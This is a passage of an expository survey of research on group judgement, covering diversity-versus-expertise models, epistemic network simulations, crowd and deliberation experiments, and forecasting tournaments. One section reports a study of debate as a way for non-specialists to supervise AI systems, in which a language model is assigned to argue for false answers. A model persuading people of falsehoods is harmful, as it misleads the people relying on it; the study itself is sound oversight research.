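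Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* models cases in which people can be misled. Each person consults a few sources of evidence, each with some chance of pointing to the right answer. The experts are the people who consult the most reliable sources, so they tend to consult the same ones, while members of a diverse team consult different sources.

Suppose each member of a three-person team can consult three of eighteen sources, and the team pools its evidence and goes with the majority, tossing a coin to break ties. If four sources are right 60% of the time and the rest 59%, a team of experts will all draw on the top four and be right about 65% of the time. A diverse team that consults nine of the slightly worse sources will be right about 71% of the time. If instead the top four are right 90% of the time and the others half the time, the experts will be right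 97% of the time, and a diverse team that misses the top four will be right only half the time.

Duijf simulated teams of nine who each used five sources out of 13 or 17. Diverse teams did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and expert teams did better when the average was 55% or 60%. Near 65% the two were close. Expert teams did better with poor sources because they avoided the worst ones, some of which were right less than half the time. It made little difference whether members shared only their opinions or all their evidence. Nine experts who shared opinions beat the single best individual by at most 1.7 percentage points, so they gained little from being a team.

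This reverses the pattern in the ring simulations, where variety helped most on the hardest problems. The results differ because weak members can do harm in Duijf's model. Nobody can see which evidence is misleading, so a weak source can outweigh a good one. In the ring simulations, everyone can see when a suggestion is lower than the current point, so a useless one does no harm. Duijf estimated that ordinary voters are in the range where expert teams win, and concluded that small citizens' assemblies should put expertise ahead of diversity if accuracy is the only aim. The estimate is rough, and the model assumes that whoever picks the team already knows who the experts are, which is what Popper objected to in Plato.

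Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, agrees with the critics that the theorem does not literally apply to real democracies, but thinks it contains a useful mechanism. In what he calls "baton-passing", one person takes a solution as far as they can, and someone with a different approach carries it further. He argues that this can also happen in bargaining between people with different values, and that it helps explain how institutions improve over time. To solve problems, the group mainly seems to need to be able to recognise an improvement. This is easy with a key that fits a lock or a proof that anyone can check, and much harder with a pension reform whose effects will take thirty years to appear.

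### Why slower communication can be more reliable

In the models so far, the group works with what its members already know. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, models a group whose members have to gather evidence. It adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which people choose between two methods, see how well their choice works and tell their neighbours in a network.

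In a medical example, doctors know that an old treatment cures half of all patients and that a new one cures either 55% or 45%, but they don't know which. Each doctor starts with some confidence that the new treatment is better, and uses it only if that confidence is above 50%. Doctors who use the old treatment learn about the new one only from colleagues who report their results. Everyone updates correctly on the results they hear, multiplying the odds that the new treatment is better by 11/9 for each cure it produces and by 9/11 for each failure.

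If the new treatment is worse, the doctors who use it will keep collecting bad results and eventually give it up. But if it is better, a run of bad luck may persuade everyone to abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show the mistake. The community stays wrong forever, even though its members are honest and reason perfectly.

Suppose the new treatment is better, and three doctors start out 60%, 75% and 90% confident that it is. They will give it up once failures outnumber cures by three, six and eleven respectively. The chance that failures ever outnumber cures by k is (9/11)ᵏ, so working alone the doctors would abandon the better treatment with probabilities of 55%, 30% and 11%.

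| How the doctors share results | At least one ends up using the better treatment | All three do |
|---|---|---|
| At once, after every patient | 89% | 89% |
| Never | 98% | 28% |
| Not until they have worked apart for a long time | 98% | 98% |

If the three doctors share each result at once, they all see the same evidence, and the group gives up on the treatment when the most confident doctor does. If they never share, it is very unlikely that all three will give up, but those who do will never find out that they were wrong. It is best for them to work apart for a long time and then share their results, because a doctor who is still using the treatment by then will have enough good results to convince the others. In the meantime, however, some patients get the worse treatment.

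Zollman found the same trade-off in simulated networks. Groups in which everyone talked to everyone settled on an answer fastest. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member heard from only two neighbours, were slower but more often right, because a misleading result took time to spread and somebody was usually still testing the better method when good results came in. In a second paper, in 2010, Zollman made both methods uncertain, so a community could drop either too early. He found that stubborn initial opinions protected the group in the same way as sparse communication. But when he combined stubborn opinions with sparse communication, the group stayed divided for too long and did worse.

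Researchers call this helpful disagreement transient diversity. It must last long enough for people to test the alternatives properly, and then end. Landemore and Sakai list errors in communication as another way to produce it. Mill's defence of eccentric opinions fits this model well, and so does the rule from the study of crowds that people should make their own estimates before hearing anyone else's. But the model gives little support to the idea that more discussion is always better, because the communities that shared everything at once went wrong most often.

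It is unclear how often this matters in real science. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), ran Zollman's model under a much wider range of conditions. Sparse communication helped only when learning was hard because there were few researchers, the studies were small and the methods differed only slightly. In the doctors' case, the better treatment will fail more often than it cures in about 26% of ten-patient studies, but in less than 0.1% of 1,000-patient studies. With studies that large, misleading results are so rare that it makes sense to publish quickly.

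Zollman's model proves that sharing more evidence can hurt a community of honest and rational people. Finding out how common this is would require measurements of real fields, such as how large their studies are and how quickly researchers abandon a method after a bad result. Grim and colleagues similarly argue that the Hong-Page model supports the claim that diversity can beat ability in some conditions, but gives no grounds for expecting this in any particular laboratory or parliament.

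### Distrust and selective sharing

Everyone in Zollman's model believes the results that others report. In *Scientific Polarization* (2018), the philosophers of science O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall changed only that assumption. The researchers in their model trust a colleague's evidence less the more that colleague's opinion differs from their own, and they ignore it if the difference is large enough.

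Suppose a doctor who is 45% confident in the new treatment hears that a colleague has cured seven patients out of ten. If the doctor fully trusted the report, their confidence would rise to 65%. But if the colleague is 75% confident, the doctor may discount the report and move only 40% of the way, to 53%, which is still enough to make the doctor try the treatment. A colleague who is 99% confident might have far better evidence, but the doctor would ignore that evidence and stay at 45%.

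In many of the simulations, the community split permanently into a group that was almost certain of the truth and a group that had stopped listening to them. This happened even though the simulated researchers all wanted the same thing, reported their results honestly, and had access to all the evidence. The more they distrusted those who disagreed with them, the fewer of them ended up believing the truth. So a society can have complete freedom of speech and still fail to correct an error, because the people who hold it no longer listen to those who could correct them.

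*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) added a propagandist to the network, with the tobacco industry in mind. Policymakers, who do no research, hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who never lies but passes on only the genuine studies that happen to support the wrong conclusion. In the simulations, the scientists could agree on the truth while the policymakers became confident of the opposite.

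In the doctors' example, each study has ten patients, and about a quarter of honest studies make the better treatment look bad, so the propagandist has plenty to choose from. Those studies have on average about three more failures than cures, whereas a typical honest study has only one more cure than failures. A policymaker would need to hear about more than three ordinary studies for each selected one before their belief moved toward the truth. Because the propagandist relies on small studies, the three philosophers recommend that research funders prefer a few large studies to many small ones.

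In this model, Mill's calm bystander will be misled if he gives equal time to the scientists and the propagandist, even though every study they report is genuine. To avoid this, he needs to know how each side chose its evidence, or to look at all the studies.

### Why a free market in ideas need not favour truth

*Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox, argues against the idea, suggested by Holmes's comparison between debate and trade, that economics can explain why free speech leads to truth. Economists can prove that a perfectly competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. But an efficient market gives people what they want, given what things cost to make. If many readers prefer stories that flatter or excite them to stories that are true, the market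 will supply those stories.

The proof also assumes that buyers know the quality of what they are buying. People can judge bread by tasting it, but they usually read about the safety of a vaccine because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell whether what they read is true. Suppose a carefully checked report costs $5,000 to produce, an invented one costs $100, and either will earn $1,000 because readers can't tell them apart. Only the invented report will make a profit, and competition among publishers will not change this.

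Goldman and Cox's argument removes one reason for expecting free speech to lead to truth, but does not prove that a regulated system would do better. A regulator also has preferences, and may be no better than readers at telling true reports from false ones. The argument weakens Holmes's test of truth more than it weakens Mill's case, which never relied on truth prevailing unaided.

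## Experiments on groups that exchange views

In mathematical models, communication can spread good evidence or entrench a mistake, depending on what the modeller assumes. Experimenters have tested this on real groups by recording what people believe before and after they learn one another's views. In some experiments people only see each other's answers, while in others they argue.

### Seeing other people's answers

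In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth. Between estimates they saw nothing, the group's average or everybody's individual answers.

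The students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. As the answers converged, the truth lay further from the middle of each group's range and closer to its edge, so the range became a worse guide to the truth. Meanwhile, the students became more confident.

The word "undermine" in the title overstates these results. By the error identity, if the spread of answers shrinks while the crowd's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the data the same year and found that they had. The groups did lose the visible disagreement that would have warned an outsider to be careful.

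The average that the students saw was also a poor statistic. Their median first guess for Switzerland's population density was 130 inhabitants per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Most guesses were too low, so seeing a mean that was much too high happened to move them in the right direction.

A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes a study published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or calories in a meal. Everyone answered three times and was paid more for a more accurate final answer. Some people worked alone, while the others belonged to networks of forty and, between answers, saw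 the average answer of the people they were linked to. In half the networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

In the equal networks, the spread of answers shrank by 43%, but errors also fell, by 23% for individuals, 12% for the group's median and 10% for its mean. People who revised their answers alone improved by only 3%, and the accuracy of their groups' averages did not change significantly.

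The average improved because people whose first answers were accurate changed them less. If everyone had given the same weight to other people's answers, the average would not have changed. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 90, 60, 50 and 40, which average 60. If each of them moves 60% of the way towards the average of the other three, the group's average stays at 60. If the person who guessed 90 moves only 20% of the way, it rises to 64.

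In the networks with a dominant member, the error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that member's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Overall there was no reliable gain. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect improvements like those in the equal networks.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats the concentration of influence as the key property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that the effect of concentrated influence also depends on the group's first guesses. In their reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people, dominant members tended to help when the first guesses included a few wild overestimates, and to hurt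 when the guesses were spread evenly around their centre.

This is because a few wild guesses can ruin an average, and a dominant member probably didn't make one of them. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess it exactly and one guesses 10,000. The plain average is 1,090. If one random member's guess gets a third of the weight and the plain average gets the rest, the result is 760 nine times out of ten, which is closer but still far off. The median is 100 without a dominant member. So the finding is a stronger argument against using a plain average than for having a dominant member.

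Participants in these experiments gave numerical answers. Becker warns that yes-or-no questions may work differently, because confident people tend to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, letting people see each other's answers may entrench the mistake.

The same research helps explain the mixed record of the Delphi method, which came out of military research in the mid-twentieth century. Experts answer separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Delphi panels have generally been more accurate than independent individuals, but not in every study. In many older comparisons, the independent individuals answered only once, so part of the panels' advantage may have come from having a second try.

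### What Asch showed about conformity

Critics of public debate often cite the experiments that Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. A student sat among actors posing as other students, and each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but in most rounds the actors all gave the same wrong one. The real students agreed with the actors in about a third of those rounds, though people judging alone almost never made a mistake.

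About a quarter of the students never went along with the actors, and conformity fell steeply when even one actor gave the right answer. In their short article *Analytical Democratic Theory*, Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022) point out that almost no students followed the actors when they could answer privately. They take this as evidence that Asch measured pressure to conform outwardly rather than a change in the students' beliefs.

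In a 1955 replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard compared people who could see one another with people who answered anonymously. Conformity was much weaker among those who answered anonymously, but Becker reports that it did not disappear. Some people apparently took the majority's answer as evidence, which is reasonable when several strangers agree and have no obvious reason to lie. Asch's work therefore supports secret ballots and gives a reason to distrust unanimous shows of hands, but it does not show that people cannot think for themselves in a group.

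### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also go wrong without any pressure, because of what they choose to discuss. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best if you knew all the facts. When every member had read all the facts, about two thirds of the members favoured that candidate before discussion, and 83% of the groups chose that candidate afterwards.

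In other groups, the researchers gave each student a different set of facts. Each student read only a few of the best candidate's strengths but all of the weaknesses, so the group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. About a quarter of these students favoured the best candidate before they talked, and fewer than one in five groups chose that candidate afterwards. The members mostly discussed facts they all already knew.

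Later researchers found the same thing many times. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 experiments of this kind and found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all of them. This is a serious problem for the argument that discussion pools scattered knowledge. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows, and the other three can confirm it when it does. In real committees, the one person who knows a fact may be the only specialist.

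In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from the same city discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their views privately before and after the discussion. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and the views within each group became more alike. Psychologists call this group polarisation. One explanation is that when most members lean one way, so do most of the arguments they hear.

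The experiment is a limited test of accuracy because its three questions mix facts with values, so there was no answer key, and because the researchers deliberately grouped like-minded people. It does show that discussion can amplify whatever lean a group starts with. Numerical estimates carry the same danger. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in an already biased crowd gather more tightly around the wrong value once they learn one another's answers.

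### When arguing helps

The clearest gains come from logic problems, where people who see the right answer can usually explain it. In the best-known example, the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule.

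David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone solved the problem, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. A majority vote would almost always have been wrong, since most members started with the wrong answer. Only about 40% of groups would have had a member who could solve it alone, so some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had found alone. The study had only twenty groups, but other researchers have found large gains too.

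Hugo Mercier and his colleagues, who have done much of the later work, found that on similar puzzles a good argument often convinced even people who had been very confident of a wrong answer. Mercier and Nicolas Claidière (2022) also found that discussion improved answers to logic problems in groups of up to about two hundred people.

Groups can improve without reaching agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that 24% to 57% of about a hundred human groups agreed completely after discussing the Wason task in a chat. The range depends on how the researchers scored members who stayed silent or did not submit a new answer. When nobody can demonstrate the answer, people may not change their minds at all. In the existential risk tournament, for example, specialists and skilled forecasters exchanged arguments for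 months and still disagreed widely.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested how discussion affects factual estimates. At a live event, one of the researchers asked a crowd of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them twenty seconds to answer each. The audience then split into groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Everyone then answered all eight questions again alone.

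Averaging the whole crowd's first answers cut the error by 52% compared with individual answers. But the average of four groups' agreed answers, from twenty people in total, had an error 49% lower than the average of 1,400 individuals' first answers. Individual answers also improved by 31% after discussion. On questions the groups had not discussed, a crowd's second answers were less than 3% better than its first, so extra time to think does not explain the gain.

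Four small groups can beat a crowd of any size because the members of a crowd share a bias, and averaging their answers does not remove it. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. They were also better than the results of applying seven simple rules to those first answers, including taking the median and trusting the most confident member. In a second experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

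These groups polarised too, with members of each group moving closer together and the groups moving further apart. This helped, because averaging the groups' answers can cancel out errors that differ between groups. A country with one national conversation, or a ministry with one committee, has no other groups to average with. So the experiment supports holding many separate discussions and then combining the results, which is close to the conclusion drawn from the models of slow communication.

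The experiment was limited because its questions were trivia that a reference book could have settled and it included no specialists to compare with the crowd. Someone who had worked at the Eiffel Tower would presumably have answered the question about it better than everyone else.

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for political questions. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with moderators, put questions to experts and politicians, and then answer the survey again. At the first one, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime, and they knew more of the relevant facts afterwards. Power companies in Texas held a series of these polls in the late 1990s, in which the share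 of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

The gains in knowledge are good evidence that ordinary people will learn about policy when they have time and a reason to. It is less clear how much of the gain came from discussion and how much from reading the papers. Much of what people learned also came from specialists, so the polls partly pass on expert knowledge. Texans became more willing to pay extra for renewable energy, but that is a change in preferences, which nobody can score as right or wrong. The polls also suggest that polarisation depends on the setting, since a random sample with a moderator and balanced papers hears more than one side.

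### Can biased people reason well together?

Farrell and colleagues use this research to criticise both sides of the argument about democracy. They start with Jason Brennan, the economist Bryan Caplan and the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who all argue that voters' biases are a reason to limit what voters decide. Caplan would leave more to markets, and Somin would rather people "vote with their feet" by moving to places whose policies they like.

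Farrell and colleagues argue that some of the psychology behind these views is out of date. Somin relied on findings that people sometimes believe a falsehood more strongly after someone corrects it, but later experiments found that this is rare. Caplan measured voters' errors by comparing their beliefs with those of economists with doctorates, so voters could never outscore the economists. Surveys of general knowledge also miss how much many citizens know about the particular issues they care about.

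Their more important argument is about the difference between individuals and groups. Brennan cites a theory by Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber that people evolved the ability to reason in order to win arguments, and he treats it as bad news for democracy. But Mercier and Sperber also hold that people are fairly good at judging other people's arguments. Someone who wants to win is strongly motivated to find the best evidence for their side. If the other side does the same and each listens to the other, the group can end up with better reasons than any unbiased member would have taken the trouble to find. In the Wason task, people who defend their own wrong answers still accept a good argument for the right one.

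Experts are biased too. *No-Bullshit Democracy* (Farrell, 2023) quotes an essay whose three writers say that experts, themselves included, can be as keen as anyone to seize on facts that suit their ideology.

They are almost as critical of democracy's defenders. Hélène Landemore suggests that if twelve jurors are wiser than one, then 41 or 123 jurors would be wiser still. But research on juries does not support such a simple rule, and in 2021 Lu Hong and Scott Page themselves concluded that a larger group is not always better at solving problems. David Estlund's claim that democracies tend to make better decisions than other systems is, as he admits, a conjecture. Farrell and colleagues think researchers should instead find out when groups reason well, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom did when she studied which communities managed to look after shared fisheries and pastures. They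 name four trade-offs:

- **Comfort and dissent.** People need to feel at ease with one another, but also free to disagree.
- **Common ground and disagreement.** A group needs some shared knowledge to work with. But groups whose members disagree at the start often solve problems better.
- **Size and variety.** Communication gets worse as a group grows, but a bigger group can include more points of view.
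- **Conformity and reputation.** Concern for one's reputation can produce reliable systems of information, and it can also produce bubbles in which everyone copies everyone else.

The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it does not cover how large a group should be or how much disagreement is enough. The argument, like Barrett's baton-passing, is most convincing where people can recognise a good answer, which is easy in the Wason task and much harder in trade policy. Stasser and Titus's groups failed without any bias or bad faith, so better motives alone would not have helped them.

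### Debates in front of judges

Mill thought free debate did most good to the calm bystander who hears both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested something like this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers to a factual question, one true and one false, on topics such as supersonic aircraft. The judges were 507 non-specialists recruited online, chosen so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

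| What the judges saw or did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser argued for one answer, true or false | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate between two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a small group | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the discussion |

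Reading a debate made judges more accurate, but advice from a single adviser did not. Accuracy rose from 41% to about 58% after the debate, though tossing a coin would have given about 50%. Voting did best, but the researchers calculated its results from judgements they had already collected, and the groups started from different levels. Discussion among the judges added nothing once they had read the debate, which makes sense if the two debaters had already made the arguments that mattered. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

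Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. When not assigned a belief, most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, and debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. In other tests, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false belief. When three copies of the same model had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority.

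When the copies did not have to agree, 26% of minority judges who were right gave up their answer, while 18% of those who were wrong switched to the right one. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and mixed panels of seven improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. The researchers had also given the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so the researchers could not tell whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped. Increasing panel size from three to seven made no reliable difference.

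### Groups of language models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, 2026) repeated the live-event experiment with groups of three small language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model gave its own answer, and then the three exchanged short messages until they agreed. When the groups estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar, their agreed answers had about 16% less error than the average of their members' first answers. Seeing one another's numbers without discussion also reduced error, but by less.

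The researchers also filled groups with copies of a single model, which is impossible with people. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking to each other, whichever model it was. Copies have much the same knowledge and make much the same mistakes, so they have little to correct in each other. Human groups can come close to this when everyone has had the same training.

The models then rated 100 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had accepted half of them for a talk and rejected the other half. Discussion brought the ratings closer to the reviewers' decisions, but reviewers can be wrong, so this measures agreement with experts rather than the quality of the papers.

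Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup was a cleaner test, because the results did not exist yet. The groups' forecasts were better than the plain average for 31 of the 44 group winners and knockout matches. Their Brier scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Bettors had the latest news about injuries and form, while the models had only the names of the teams and training data that ended in July 2025 at the latest. But favourites won 35 of the 44, and 44 results are too few to show modest differences in skill.

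In all three tests, the best single model beat the mixed group. Google's model was best at the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was best at the papers. Someone who chose Google's model to judge the papers because it did well with the jars would have done worse than the group.

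## Forecasting contests between experts, skilled amateurs and crowds

Forecasts of wars, elections and economies are closer to the questions governments have to answer than trivia or logic puzzles are, and they can eventually be checked against what happened. Since the 1980s, researchers have run contests that compare the probabilities given to the same events by specialists, generalists, volunteers, simple statistical rules and, more recently, AI systems.

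### Experts against simple rules

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large contest of this kind and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By 2003, he had collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's deficit growing, shrinking or staying about the same. Each expert answered some questions inside their speciality and some outside it.

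Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of Berkeley students who had read short briefings, and with forecasts made by simple rules. One rule, which he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts, was to give every outcome the same probability. Others were to predict that events would happen as often as they had in the past, or to extend recent trends. The experts beat the students but had trouble beating the forecasts based on past frequencies, and the best statistical models clearly beat the experts. Specialists did hardly any better on their own subject than experts from other fields. Style of thinking mattered more than specialist knowledge. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them.

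Many people remember Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* only for its comparison of experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later complained, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, that reviewers who wanted to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The book did not show that experts were no better than dart-throwing, and it had no data on whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead. It also provides little evidence about crowds of amateurs, because the main human comparison group for the specialists was other professionals.

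Social scientists later had similar trouble predicting trends in their own subject. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and many colleagues, reports two contests that began in 2020. The organisers gave teams of researchers past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and the teams predicted the figures for each month of the following year. The first contest had 86 teams, and the second, which started six months later with newer data, had 120.

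On average, the teams of social scientists were no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that the latest value or the long-run average would continue. Nor were they more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic, mixed several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. The public's combined forecast had an advantage over the separate teams because averaging alone removes some error. So the result doesn't show that the typical member of the public forecast as well as the typical social scientist.

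### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked a few dozen people to estimate the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions secede over the same periods. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all of these forecasts.

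| | Specialists' Brier score | Non-specialists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Someone who had said 0% for every country and period would have scored about 0.08 on the nuclear questions, so the specialists' score of 0.034 shows that they could tell likely cases from unlikely ones. They even beat a rule that used the actual frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists had no advantage on border questions, where everyone's errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions.

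Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, but the nuclear specialists overestimated the risk less than the others did. The researchers also found that the specialists' lead would have been bigger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. A few good guesses about three countries could therefore produce much of the specialists' lead. The forecasters also had about an hour for the nuclear questions and could give probabilities only in tenths, so 65% of all the answers were zero. Still, the nuclear result is a reason not to treat Tetlock's book as proof that specialist knowledge never helps. Specialists could see which governments had weapons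 programmes and why, whereas border changes often depended on wars that few people of any background foresaw.

### The Good Judgment Project and the 30% claim

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year contest to improve forecasts of world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to short courses in probability or to teams, and both made forecasts more accurate. Each year they also put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. Most contest winners slip back towards the average the following year because they won partly by luck, but the superforecasters did not, which is good evidence that much of their success was skill.

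Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, attribute the gains to better forecasters, psychological interventions, better statistical methods and finer probability scales. The best-known claim about the project overstates the role of selecting forecasters by track record, which was one of several measures.

One claim is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who could read secret information, by 30%. It began with a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and Mellers and colleagues repeated it in a 2017 paper. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, found that the underlying study, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, did not test superforecasters separately. Goldstein and colleagues compared a prediction market open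 only to intelligence analysts with several ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts.

| How the volunteers' forecasts were combined | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Notably worse |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About equal |
| The most accurate of about twenty statistical methods | About 30% better |

The winning method weighted each person's latest forecast by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The push corrects for averages being too close to 50% when people hold different pieces of evidence. For example, squaring odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, which raises a forecast of 70% to 84%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it does not, so the adjustment helps only when the average is too close to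 50%.

The researchers chose this method after seeing the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is, although several others came within 2% of it. The analysts' market had few traders, and such markets work badly. It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble. The fairest reading is that thousands of volunteers with public information can match analysts when both groups use the same kind of market, and that a good formula adds a lot of accuracy.

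Researchers have also disagreed about whether the analysts' market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner concluded in 2018 that it was. The reports seldom stated probabilities, so five other analysts gave their own forecasts, then read the reports and wrote down the probabilities they thought the reports implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion. The accuracy of each reader's estimates from the reports was almost perfectly correlated (0.98) with the accuracy of that reader's own forecasts. The readers' average Brier scores for the reports also ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the scores may have depended more on who read the reports than on how accurate the reports were.

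### How rarely crowds have met groups of experts

Few forecasting contests have compared a crowd with an equally large group of experts, which is the fair comparison. Technicalities and colleagues were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple models. But they found surprisingly few studies that compared good forecasters with experts, and only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, the forecasters were about 3% better.

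In the other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them for a good combined forecast. The study the reviewers judged best found that trained forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The reviewers suspected that the bar for becoming a top forecaster was low, and that experts might reach it with some basic training and regular practice. They also guessed that specialist knowledge would help more in complex subjects such as machine learning.

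Warren Hatch runs Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions. He replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters. He also thought that organisations should combine superforecasters with experts. Both points are reasonable, but the first weakens the popular belief that superforecasters have repeatedly beaten experts.

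### The existential risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran a much better comparison in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's arguments. The organisers paid prizes for accuracy, persuasive reasoning and predicting what other participants would say. The last of these gave people a reason to take questions seriously even if nobody could score the answers for decades.

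By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

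The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain several times larger than the difference between the superforecasters and the experts. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed no change. Many questions were easy for these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, though a rule that assumes no change can never predict the start of a war.

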